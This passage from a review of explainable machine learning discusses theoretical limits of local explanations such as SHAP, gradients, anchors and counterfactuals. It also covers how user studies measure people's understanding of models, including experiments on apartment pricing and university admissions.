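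The redrawing can be very slight. Günther and colleagues take linear functions and allow wiggles too small to notice at normal scale. That alone makes gradients fully uninformative, because the slope at any one point could come from a wiggle instead of the overall line. But the functions are still almost straight, so a user could learn the model quite well from two accurate outputs some distance apart.

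An explanation can also be informative without identifying the model. The polynomial g expands to −2x² + 5x − 2, so both f and g belong to the class of polynomials of degree at most 2 with coefficients no larger than 5, for which gradients are informative. A user who knew that the model was in this class still could not choose between 3 and −5.

### SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals

The other three methods follow a similar pattern, although the reasons differ.

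| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth; additive models whose curves are such trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100 per cent | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100 per cent | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a limited rate of change, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
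| Counterfactual that is certainly the closest | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

Unlike gradients, SHAP values draw on the model's behaviour far from x₀, but the SHAP values for one person depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that match the person exactly on at least one input. If incomes and other inputs vary continuously, a random sample will contain no such cases. Without changing the person's SHAP values, a tree of unlimited depth can then put a tiny box around each sampled case, give it any output, and adjust the outputs elsewhere to restore the average.

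A reader who has the graphs of an additive model can look up anyone's score. A SHAP value gives the height of one curve at one point, measured from that curve's average. If the curve could be arbitrarily jagged, the reader can't infer the heights on either side from that value. So a model can be easy to read when shown in full and still be impossible to infer from one explanation.

However, the theorem assumes continuous inputs, so its proof doesn't cover the many real inputs that are counts or categories. If thousands of a bank's customers have missed exactly two payments, the SHAP values of an applicant who has also missed two do depend on how the model treats others who have missed two.

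How much an anchor reveals depends on its precision. If a rule is right for every case that meets its conditions, the user knows the output for all of them. If it is right for 95 per cent, the exceptions could include any of the particular people the user wants to know about, and Günther and colleagues class the anchor as uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. But a user who applies the rule to random people who meet its conditions will still be right about 95 per cent of the time. The theory covers only conclusions that are certain, and Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on high probability for future work. An explanation classed as uninformative could therefore still raise someone's score on a comprehension test.

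How much a counterfactual reveals about a model depends on whether it is the closest one. If the bank could guarantee that no smaller change would have reversed the refusal, the applicant would know that the model would also refuse everyone who differs from them by less than that. Without the guarantee, they learn only the outcome for one more imaginary person. Programs that search for counterfactuals rarely guarantee that they have found the closest one. Finding the smallest change to one fact at a time doesn't help either, because it only covers people who match the applicant on everything else.

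An applicant can learn more from a counterfactual if they have a little extra information. Suppose the bank says, "With no missed payments, you would have scored 7", and the applicant also knows that a £10,000 change in income never moves the score by more than 2 points. The pass mark is 5, so the applicant can conclude that with no missed payments they could earn £10,000 less and still get the loan. The formula confirms this, since their score would be 4 − 0 + 1 = 5. If the bank had said only "you would have got the loan", the applicant wouldn't have known how far above the pass mark they would have scored.

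Günther and colleagues suggest that providers could attach this kind of information to their explanations. For instance, a gradient becomes informative for all smooth functions with bounded slopes if the provider also guarantees a limit on how much the gradient varies within a stated distance of the case.

Some of the positive results are weaker than they look. For example, a decision tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves, and a counterfactual is informative about such trees because it uses up one leaf, leaving one fewer for everyone else. This only matters when a sample is so hard to fit that the tree would need all its leaves. Nobody could use this information to predict the model's decision about their neighbour. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that being informative is necessary for a good explanation but far from sufficient, and that their definition doesn't show what the information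 is or how to extract it.

### When more explanations help

People sometimes collect many explanations of single decisions to try to piece together the whole model. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations. For gradients, the proof changes the function in a separate small region around each explained case. For anchors, the result holds only if the rules don't overlap, because two imperfect rules can combine into a perfect one.

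When the class of models is restricted, a few explanations can reveal a lot about the model. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start from the fact that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so a single gradient reveals them all. They then show how to copy a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and the gradient is constant within each one.

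Their algorithm picks a random line through the space of inputs and compares gradients along it, repeatedly halving the interval until it finds a jump in the gradient. A jump occurs where one unit switches on or off, and its size gives that unit's weights apart from their signs, which a second step works out. For a network with h hidden units, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. In experiments on image classifiers, a simpler method that fitted a new model to the gradients needed far fewer queries than fitting one to the outputs alone, even when the attacker didn't know the network's design.

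This creates a problem for companies that want to explain decisions but keep the model secret. Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because they reveal little of the model. But explanations that teach a customer a lot about the model would also help a competitor copy it. The main difference is that the attacker in this work chooses which cases to ask about, while a customer usually gets one explanation of their own case.

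### Guessing which way the output will move

Applicants often have a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study how well a list of contributions can answer it. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, as the applicant's SHAP values add up to 1 − 8 = −7. It is *linear* if, for any model that adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes along a path from a reference case to the real one.

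Suppose a user has to decide, from the contributions alone, whether the output falls or rises as an input increases. Call "it falls" the first hypothesis and "it rises" the second. The rule's specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that they reject it when the second is true. Both figures refer to the worst case over all the models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

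specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the contributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

For example, the model x² − x gives an output of 0 for a person with x = 1. The slope there is 1, so increasing x a little raises the output. If half of the comparison group has x = 0.8 and the other half has x = −0.8, their outputs are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. Because x is the only input, completeness forces its contribution to be 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. This is negative even though a slightly higher x would raise the output. The negative sign comes from the model's behaviour at −0.8, which has nothing to do with its behaviour near 1. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form ax² − x (and versions with higher powers) and draw a from a standard bell curve. With comparison groups like this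 one, the sign of the contribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The proof of the general theorem relies on the same weakness. For any behaviour near the person's case and any contribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by changing its output far from the case until the average gives that contribution. A model whose output rises near the case can therefore have the same contribution as one whose output falls there. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include these constructions. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough, but linear models are not, which is why SHAP works perfectly for the loan formula.

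This result covers the worst case, and explanations might work better on the networks that developers actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They nudged inputs up and down and compared the real effects with those predicted from the contributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the tables, but every method performed about as well as guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables are often quite simple, which would fit the theory of Günther and colleagues.

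They recommend deciding what the user wants to know, then running the model many times to find the answer. For example, an X-ray classifier might be relying on a ten-pixel watermark. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this more than 90 per cent of the time without false alarms. An applicant who has the loan formula can answer such questions with a single calculation, but an applicant who could enter invented cases into the bank's system could also answer them without seeing the formula. Some of the advantage of a transparent model therefore comes from being able to try out cases, which a company could also offer for a black box.

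### What people bring to an explanation

Real users start with beliefs about a model, some vague and some wrong, rather than a precisely defined class of functions. Most people would guess that a bank's score doesn't differ greatly between similar applicants. If they are right, they can learn something from an explanation even without the guarantee that the theory requires, but if they are wrong, they may become confident about something false. In the example with f and g, a user who assumed a straight line would predict 3 when the answer was −5.

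People seem to fill gaps in explanations with assumptions. In a user study reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants generally read correctly what the explanations covered. When an explanation didn't cover something they wanted to know, they rarely concluded that the information was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from it. This happened with lists of contributions, counterfactuals, and graphs of how the model's output for one person changes with one input.

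How much an explanation helps also depends on the user's knowledge of the subject. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that explanations can help people know what a model will output without relying on their intuitions about the task, because explanations derive from the model. They argue that people do need those intuitions to know when the output is wrong. A doctor who sees that a model counted asthma as a sign of low risk can suspect a mistake only if they already know that asthma is dangerous. In the experiments, people agreed with a model's prediction more often when the explanation matched their intuitions. They also agreed more often when the researchers had disguised the task so that people couldn't use their intuitions.

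Many users also need to know much less than the theory measures. A loan officer may only need to know whether an applicant will pass, and a rough idea of the score is enough for that unless it is close to 5. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. They imagine an ideal reasoner who has all the facts of a case and the model's output, and knows how these relate to the truth, such as whether a patient has a disease. An explanation adds nothing for this reasoner, because it was calculated from the facts and output the reasoner already has. Anyone who expects explanations to help people decide is therefore assuming that people can't extract everything from the facts by themselves.

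The user in the theory of Günther and colleagues can hold an infinite set of functions in mind and discard exactly the right ones. That user could answer every question about a neural network from a printout of all its weights, whereas a person could do almost nothing with the printout.

Some questions about a fully visible model are hard even for a computer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions, certain questions are easier for linear models and decision trees than for neural networks. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare questions about one decision with questions about the whole model. For example, they ask for the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the values of the rest.

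For a linear model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, a program can find this set quickly for one person's decision. Finding a single set that settles every possible decision is much harder, and if the standard assumptions hold, no program can always do it quickly. For decision trees, it is easy to find a set that settles every decision but hard to find one for a single decision. So even when a program has access to every weight or branch, one question may be much easier to answer than the other, and which one depends on the type of model.

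## How a person's understanding of a model is measured

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they give people a task that should be easier for those who understand the model, and score their answers. The choice of task depends on what counts as understanding. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) calls a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output, and can reliably alter that response.

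This is less demanding than Lipton's requirement that a person can work through the whole calculation. Suppose the bank published its three weights but also added a secret number of points to every score. An applicant would know that another missed payment lowers a score by three points, but couldn't work out anyone's score. As Weld and Bansal note, anyone who can predict the output can predict the effect of a change, but the reverse isn't true. By their definition, a linear model with thousands of words as inputs can still be intelligible, because a reader can look up any word's weight and see what removing the word would do.

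The table applies the common measures to the invented bank.

| Measure | Example | Score | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the neighbour get the loan? | Share of answers that match the model | 50 per cent if the bank accepts half of the test cases |
| Forward simulation with numbers | What will the neighbour score? | Distance between the guess and the model's score | No fixed value |
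| Counterfactual simulation | The bank refused this applicant. Would it still refuse with no missed payments? | Share of answers that match the model | 50 per cent if half of the changes reverse the decision |
| Effect of one feature | Does another year in the job raise the score, lower it or leave it alone? | Share of correct answers | 33 per cent |
| Most important feature | Which of the three facts mattered most? | Agreement with a ranking taken from the model | 33 per cent |
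| Spotting errors | Which of these refusals were mistakes? | Errors caught, set against false alarms | Depends on how many refusals the person marks |
| Editing an input | Change this application so that it passes. | Share that pass, or points gained | No fixed value |
| Self-report | Do you understand how the bank decides? | Average rating | None, since no answer is wrong |

### Predicting the output

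*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes forward simulation as giving a person an input and an explanation and asking what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. The mix of test cases matters, because if the bank refused 80 per cent of them, someone who always answered "refused" would score 80 per cent. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten test cases from each of two classes, so the expected score from guessing was 50 per cent.

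When the output is a number, the usual score is the simulation error:

simulation error = |m − u|

Here m is the model's output and u is the person's guess. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap counts. The formula gives the neighbour a score of 5, so a person who guesses 3 and a person who guesses 7 both have an error of 2. Without the bars, the two errors would average to zero.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used this score for a model that priced New York apartments. An average error means little alone, because $200,000 would be poor if all the apartments cost about the same and good if their prices differed by millions. The researchers therefore gave every group the same apartments and predictions, and varied only how they presented the model.

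They also asked people to estimate what each apartment had sold for, and measured how far that estimate was from the model's prediction. This second gap shows how closely people follow the model. Someone who knows exactly what the model will predict but thinks the prediction is wrong has a simulation error of zero and a large second gap.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed testing counterfactual simulation by asking people what would have to change for the model to give a desired output. Because open-ended answers are slow to collect, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people a case, the model's output and an altered version of the case, and asked what the model would output for the altered version. Each altered case had a 50 per cent chance of getting the same output as the original, so guessing would be right half the time.

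### Questions about features and rules

A person may know something about a model without being able to predict its output. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a 12-question quiz about a model that sorted university applicants into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. Three questions asked whether raising one attribute would increase, decrease or not affect an applicant's chances. Four asked which of several changes would help most, and five asked people to predict a decision or pick the strongest of three applicants.

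Questions about the most important feature are harder to mark because the answer key is itself an explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compares each participant's top three features with the SHAP ranking. The score, called nDCG, gives more credit for putting important features first, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the refused applicant, SHAP ranks missed payments first, but income and missed payments tie in the list that measures from zero, so the answer "income" would be wrong by the first list and right by the second. People who had seen SHAP values would also have an advantage, since they could remember the answer.

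Researchers can also ask people to describe the model's rule in their own words. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people may guess the answer or recognise one they couldn't have produced. The questions in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) have five options, so a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time. Open-ended answers avoid this problem, but someone has to judge them. Baer and colleagues had two people classify 200 short answers, and the two initially disagreed on 27.

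People who can predict a model's decisions can't always describe how it makes them. In an experiment by Baer and colleagues, 200 participants saw a wavy line with part of it highlighted and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. The rule was that a peak in the relevant stretch meant class A and a valley meant class B. In the group whose highlighting was always in the right place, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, but only 12 of those 23 named peaks and valleys as the pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the highlighting without working out the rule, or may have been unable to put the rule into words.

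### Catching errors and changing the output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used two unusual apartments to test whether people could detect a model's errors. One was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the odd combination, so its price was far too high. People who noticed this should have given a much lower estimate of their own, but someone who knows the housing market could do that without knowing anything about the model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* tests error detection more directly by asking people to identify the ranges of feature values where the model makes systematic errors.

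In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people rewrite hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its prediction that a review was genuine or fake. Participants had three minutes per review and had to preserve the reviewer's account of the stay. The researchers measured the average fall in the model's confidence and the share of reviews whose predicted label changed. They argue that this method can detect partial understanding, since a person may learn which words matter without learning how they all combine.

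Participants saw the model's confidence update as they typed, so they could also succeed by trial and error. For one of the models, people who had seen no explanation reversed 15 per cent of the test verdicts. Only a higher rate would be evidence that an explanation helped.

### Asking people whether they understand

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect. Cheng and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with "I understand the admission algorithm" on a seven-point scale. Such ratings can be badly wrong. Baer and colleagues gave one group highlighting that overlapped the relevant stretch by only 55 per cent. That group predicted 52.5 per cent of cases correctly, close to guessing, yet 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent in the group with fully correct highlighting. No rating had an average correlation with prediction accuracy above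 0.24 across the four groups. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted their accuracy.

Self-report might also favour one kind of disclosure. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which insufficient single-decision explanations gave people, especially non-experts, an illusion of understanding. Cheng and colleagues suspect the opposite bias when people see a model's workings, because the visible complexity may make them think they understand less than they do. If both are right, self-ratings would overstate how well people understand a model from single-decision explanations and understate how well they understand a transparent one.

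Researchers still often ask people to rate their own understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) classified 97 user studies by what they measured. By its lists, 25 studies tested understanding with right and wrong answers and 22 asked people to rate it, including nine that did both. The other 59 didn't measure understanding of the model. Trust was measured in 31 studies, more than tested understanding and more than asked for ratings of it.

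More recent reviews suggest that the terms and measures are still unsettled. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and note that researchers often use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists many rating items, such as "Explanations are easily understandable." A person could agree with that statement while knowing almost nothing about the model. One study in the same review used a better measure, comparing how important people thought each feature was with its importance in the model.

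### When the explanation contains the answer

Forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it is flawed because the explanation may reveal the output. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the model's predicted probability, so people only have to read it off. The refused applicant's list of contributions has the same problem, because anyone who knows the pass mark can add up +6, −6 and +1 and see that the bank refused. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that tested people on the same cases they had seen explained.

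In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people first study 16 cases with the model's outputs, then predict the outputs for new cases. They then study the same 16 cases again, this time with explanations, and predict the new cases again without explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but a second look at the 16 cases might help by itself. A control group that saw the 16 cases twice without explanations would measure that effect.

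Taking explanations away also means that the test partly measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to retain what they had learned. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by inserting one test review after every two practice reviews. Baer and colleagues left the highlighting visible during the test. This didn't give away the answer, because the highlighting showed where to look but not whether a peak meant class A or class B.

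Withholding the explanation during the test is harder to justify for a transparent model, because someone who receives the bank's formula can keep it and would normally look up its weights when using it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left the weights on the screen while people guessed the model's predictions. This tests whether people can apply a model, whereas removing the formula tests how much of it they remember. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), which compares two forms of explanation and a mixture of them, tests each participant both with and without the explanation in view.

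### When people answer from common sense

Most people would guess that higher grades improve an applicant's chances, even without seeing the admissions model. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three attributes and asked about "Unnamed Attribute 1" instead. A control group that saw only a list of the attributes averaged 4.6 correct answers out of 12 through guesswork and common sense. Hiding the names also led some participants to say they couldn't fully trust an algorithm with "mystery variables".

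A second solution is to choose a task about which people have little prior knowledge. Arora and colleagues picked fake hotel reviews because people can identify them only about 60 per cent of the time, and Baer and colleagues used artificial wavy lines. Prior knowledge then influences the results less, but the tasks are also less like assessing a loan or a diagnosis, where people have expectations and use them to make sense of an explanation.

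Hase and Bansal kept familiar topics but chose cases so that the model was wrong on half of them. Their model for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 was right about 83 per cent of the time. On an ordinary sample, a person who knew everyone's true income but nothing about the model could therefore predict about 83 per cent of its outputs correctly. On the chosen cases, that person would score only 50 per cent. A drawback is that participants see far more of the model's mistakes than they would in ordinary use.

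### How many questions, and about what

A person who guesses on a single yes-or-no question has an even chance of appearing to understand the model. On 20 such questions, the chance of guessing at least 16 correctly is about 0.6 per cent. A large group of participants averages out individual luck, but if everyone answers the same question, the result still depends on that question. The flat with three bathrooms might have been unusually easy or hard to recognise as a mistake, and more participants wouldn't show which. Rong and colleagues similarly criticise ratings based on one statement, which can't cover everything that a word like "trust" involves.

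Group averages can also mislead. With fully correct highlighting, participants in the experiment by Baer and colleagues averaged 69 per cent, but their scores fell into two clusters, one high and one near 50 per cent. The explanations worked well for some people and hardly at all for others, although the average alone could suggest that most people had learned a little.

A researcher could favour either disclosure by asking mostly about the applicant's own case or mostly about the neighbour's, so the subject of the questions matters at least as much as their number. Counterfactual simulation tends to suit single-decision explanations because it stays close to an explained case, and forward simulation on unrelated cases suits whole-model explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim think that knowing a model's general patterns matters for science and for detecting bias, while knowing the reasons for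 one decision matters to someone who needs that decision justified. A fair test would therefore cover both kinds of knowledge and score them separately, because a combined score would depend on how many questions of each kind the researcher included.

### From the test to real decisions

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a model's help. In human-grounded evaluation, which includes the simulation tests, people (often laypeople) do a simplified task. In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a property of the model, such as its number of terms, without involving people. The calculation is informative only if earlier experiments have shown that the property helps people.

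In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a simplified task carry over to a real one. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and a simulated AI classified each plate by whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of its nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Each explanation covered a single decision. Half of the explanations showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other half listed the ingredients it had recognised.

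In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62 per cent | 38 per cent |
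| **Judging the food** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63 per cent | 48 per cent |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the second task, they preferred the list of ingredients, although it left them worse at catching the AI's errors, and they rated their understanding about equally with both explanations. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the list. The prediction scores wouldn't have helped, since they were the same for both. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two experiments and got the same main results.

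They suggest that attention explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but they can ignore it when judging a plate of food. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them think harder about the explanations.

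The experiments are stronger evidence against ratings than against simulation tests. Overall accuracy in judging the food didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and a difference in accuracy appeared only when the AI was wrong. Catching those errors also didn't require much understanding of the AI. In one case it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who saw four plates of fries beside the churros could spot the mistake.

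How closely a quiz reflects real use depends on who needs the explanation. A loan officer with forty scores to check can accept a recommendation without reading the reasons, so a quiz may overstate what they would learn at work. A refused applicant has a strong motive to read the explanation and isn't making a decision jointly with the model. For them, predicting what the bank would do if their circumstances changed is close to the real task.

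## Experiments that show or hide the workings of the same model

Some researchers keep the model the same and vary only how much of it they show, so any difference in what people understand can't be due to the model. The model must be simple enough to display, so the "black box" in these experiments is usually a readable model with its workings hidden. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a study of how people read decision trees and logistic regression, gives another reason to use readable models. Post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, so when someone misjudges the model, it is hard to tell whether they misread the explanation or the explanation was wrong.

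The drawback is that people who can't see the model's workings are usually shown only examples of its outputs. If they understand the model less than people who can see its workings, a good explanation of a single decision might still have helped them catch up.

### An admissions model with fifteen attributes

Cheng and colleagues used a linear model to sort university applicants into four grades based on fifteen attributes, including test scores and academic results. They trained it on 100 invented applicants, based on a public university's statistics, whom two of the researchers had graded by hand. They recruited 199 participants online, about 70 per cent of whom said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

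The researchers built four versions of a screen that showed an applicant's attributes and the model's decision. In the two interactive versions, people could change the attributes and see how the decision changed. In the two static versions, they could only scroll through a fixed set of applicants. One version of each kind also had a "white-box" bar chart, which showed how the weighted attributes added up to the applicant's total and marked the boundaries between grades. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

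| What people saw | Correct answers out of 12 | Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Static, no chart | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Static, with chart | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Interactive, no chart | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with chart | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues report that showing the workings in a chart added 1.09 correct answers and that interactivity added 2.06. The gains calculated from the group averages are smaller, about 0.7 for the chart (0.8 in the static version and 0.6 in the interactive one) and 1.6 for interactivity. The published figures are probably higher because the regression grouped the control group with the people who had the static version and no chart. Its baseline of 4.88 is roughly midway between those two groups' averages. By a rough calculation from the published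 standard errors, the 0.7 gain is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence that the chart helped is weaker than the paper suggests.

The paper also describes all four versions as significantly better than the list of attributes, but its table doesn't appear to support this for the static version without a chart. That version has a gain of 0.55 with a standard error of 0.45, and an estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. People may have learned little or nothing about the model by looking through applicants and their results.

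The white-box chart explained a single decision. It broke down one applicant's score, much as the list +6, −6, +1 broke down the refused applicant's, and nobody saw the model's weights on their own. The experiment therefore suggests that people learn something from single-decision explanations of a linear model that they don't learn from outputs alone. It can't show whether they would have learned more from the full list of fifteen weights.

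People who could change the attributes but had no chart got almost one more answer right than people who had only the chart. This fits the recommendation by Bilodeau and colleagues to answer questions about a model by running it on more cases. But seven of the quiz's twelve questions were about the effect of a change, which favoured this approach. Cheng and colleagues describe people using the screens to answer the quiz, so people with an interactive version may have been able to enter the exact change described in a question. They also took longer. People who had the chart and could also change the attributes still got more than a third of the answers wrong.

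Self-reported understanding rose with interactivity but not with the chart. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but scored no better. Having a bachelor's degree was associated with scoring about one point higher, but not with higher self-ratings. Neither technical experience nor education changed how much the different versions helped. Trust in the model was about the same in all five groups. Comments from some participants suggest this was because they disliked the idea of a machine making the final decision or worried that it would miss exceptional cases, and knowing how the model added up its scores didn't address either concern.

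### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model's weights. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people in the US estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of New York, most of them with the help of a linear model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat: its bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, maintenance fee, days on the market, and distances from the subway and a school. Some people had a model that used only the bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight facts. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the other half saw only which facts it used and the price it predicted. A fifth group had no model.

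To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave bathrooms and floor area the same weights in both models and chose flats for which both models predicted the same rounded price. The models were also about equally accurate. Participants first practiced on ten flats, seeing the model's price and then the real one. For each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves.

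People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. The worst group's average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's, for flats that sold for $1.2 million on average. A second experiment found the same pattern with 750 new participants, who priced the same flats at a tenth of the original prices to resemble those in the rest of the country.

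Lipton's argument implied that seeing a model's workings would help less as the model grew. Here, seeing them was a disadvantage with only eight features. Anyone with a calculator and enough patience could have worked out the eight-feature model's price exactly, but most people evidently didn't. People with a hidden model could only extrapolate from the prices they had already seen, and this worked better than whatever method the eight-weight group used.

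The comparison between the eight-weight group and the rest was unplanned, which calls for some caution, although the result replicated. The number of weights may also not be the only cause. The eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms, to correct for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. A reader who took this to mean that larger flats were cheaper might have been confused or thought it was a mistake. Mumuni and Mumuni's warning about inputs that rise and fall together applies to this kind of weight.

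A small pilot for a later experiment gives some evidence that people remembered the two-feature model. For each flat, participants estimated the price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate. Those who saw the two weights made first estimates closer to the model's prediction, before they had seen it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the weights ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) and were applying them to new flats.

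These are good results for small transparent models, but the people with hidden models received no explanation. If they had seen a list of contributions for each flat, they might have worked out the weights by division, as the refused applicant could, and guessed the model's predictions as well as the people who saw the weights, or they might never have thought of dividing. We can't tell which from these experiments.

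Understanding the model better didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary flats, the final estimates of people who saw the two weights were no closer to the model's prices than those of people with the hidden eight-feature model. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prices. In the New York experiment, people who saw the two weights rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant in the second experiment. People with a model made smaller errors on ordinary flats than people without one. Which version they had made little difference, since the average errors of the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000, or about 1 per cent of the average price.

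### The flat with three bathrooms

The model overpriced the last two flats, which were the unusual ones. The invented flat with three bathrooms had 726 square feet. The two-feature model counted $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, for a total of $1,776,000. A fixed deduction and rounding brought the price to $1.5 million.

The researchers expected people who could see the weights to be better at spotting the mistake, but they were worse. People who saw the two weights estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's price. In general, people who saw weights gave estimates closer to the model's than people who didn't. With prices cut to a tenth, the two-weight group's average estimate was $146,000, against the model's $150,000.

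The other unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, so the researchers could compare estimates with its selling price. People who saw the model's weights made larger errors than people who didn't, and people with no model were the most accurate.

In a third experiment, 999 people priced all twelve flats before they heard anything about a model. They then saw the model's price for each flat and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a standard formula:

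weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

For example, someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same whether people saw the two-feature model's weights, had the hidden eight-feature model, or were told that the hidden model's prices came from a "human expert". But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the prices of the unusual flats.

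Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose information overload as one of two reasons for the change. People who saw the weights had more to look at, which in this account made them less likely to notice a flat's odd layout. In the third experiment, people studied every flat before any weights appeared.

The other reason is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. Those who knew the two weights guessed the model's price accurately, so they were looking at a number that was much too high. People with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, and this mistake helped them price the flat. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead, which the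 model couldn't have influenced.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this account. The researchers used only the two-feature model and no longer asked people to guess what price it would predict, which removed that anchor. With each unusual flat, they showed half the participants a message in red, telling them that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into consideration. The two unusual flats were the one with 726 square feet and another with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet.

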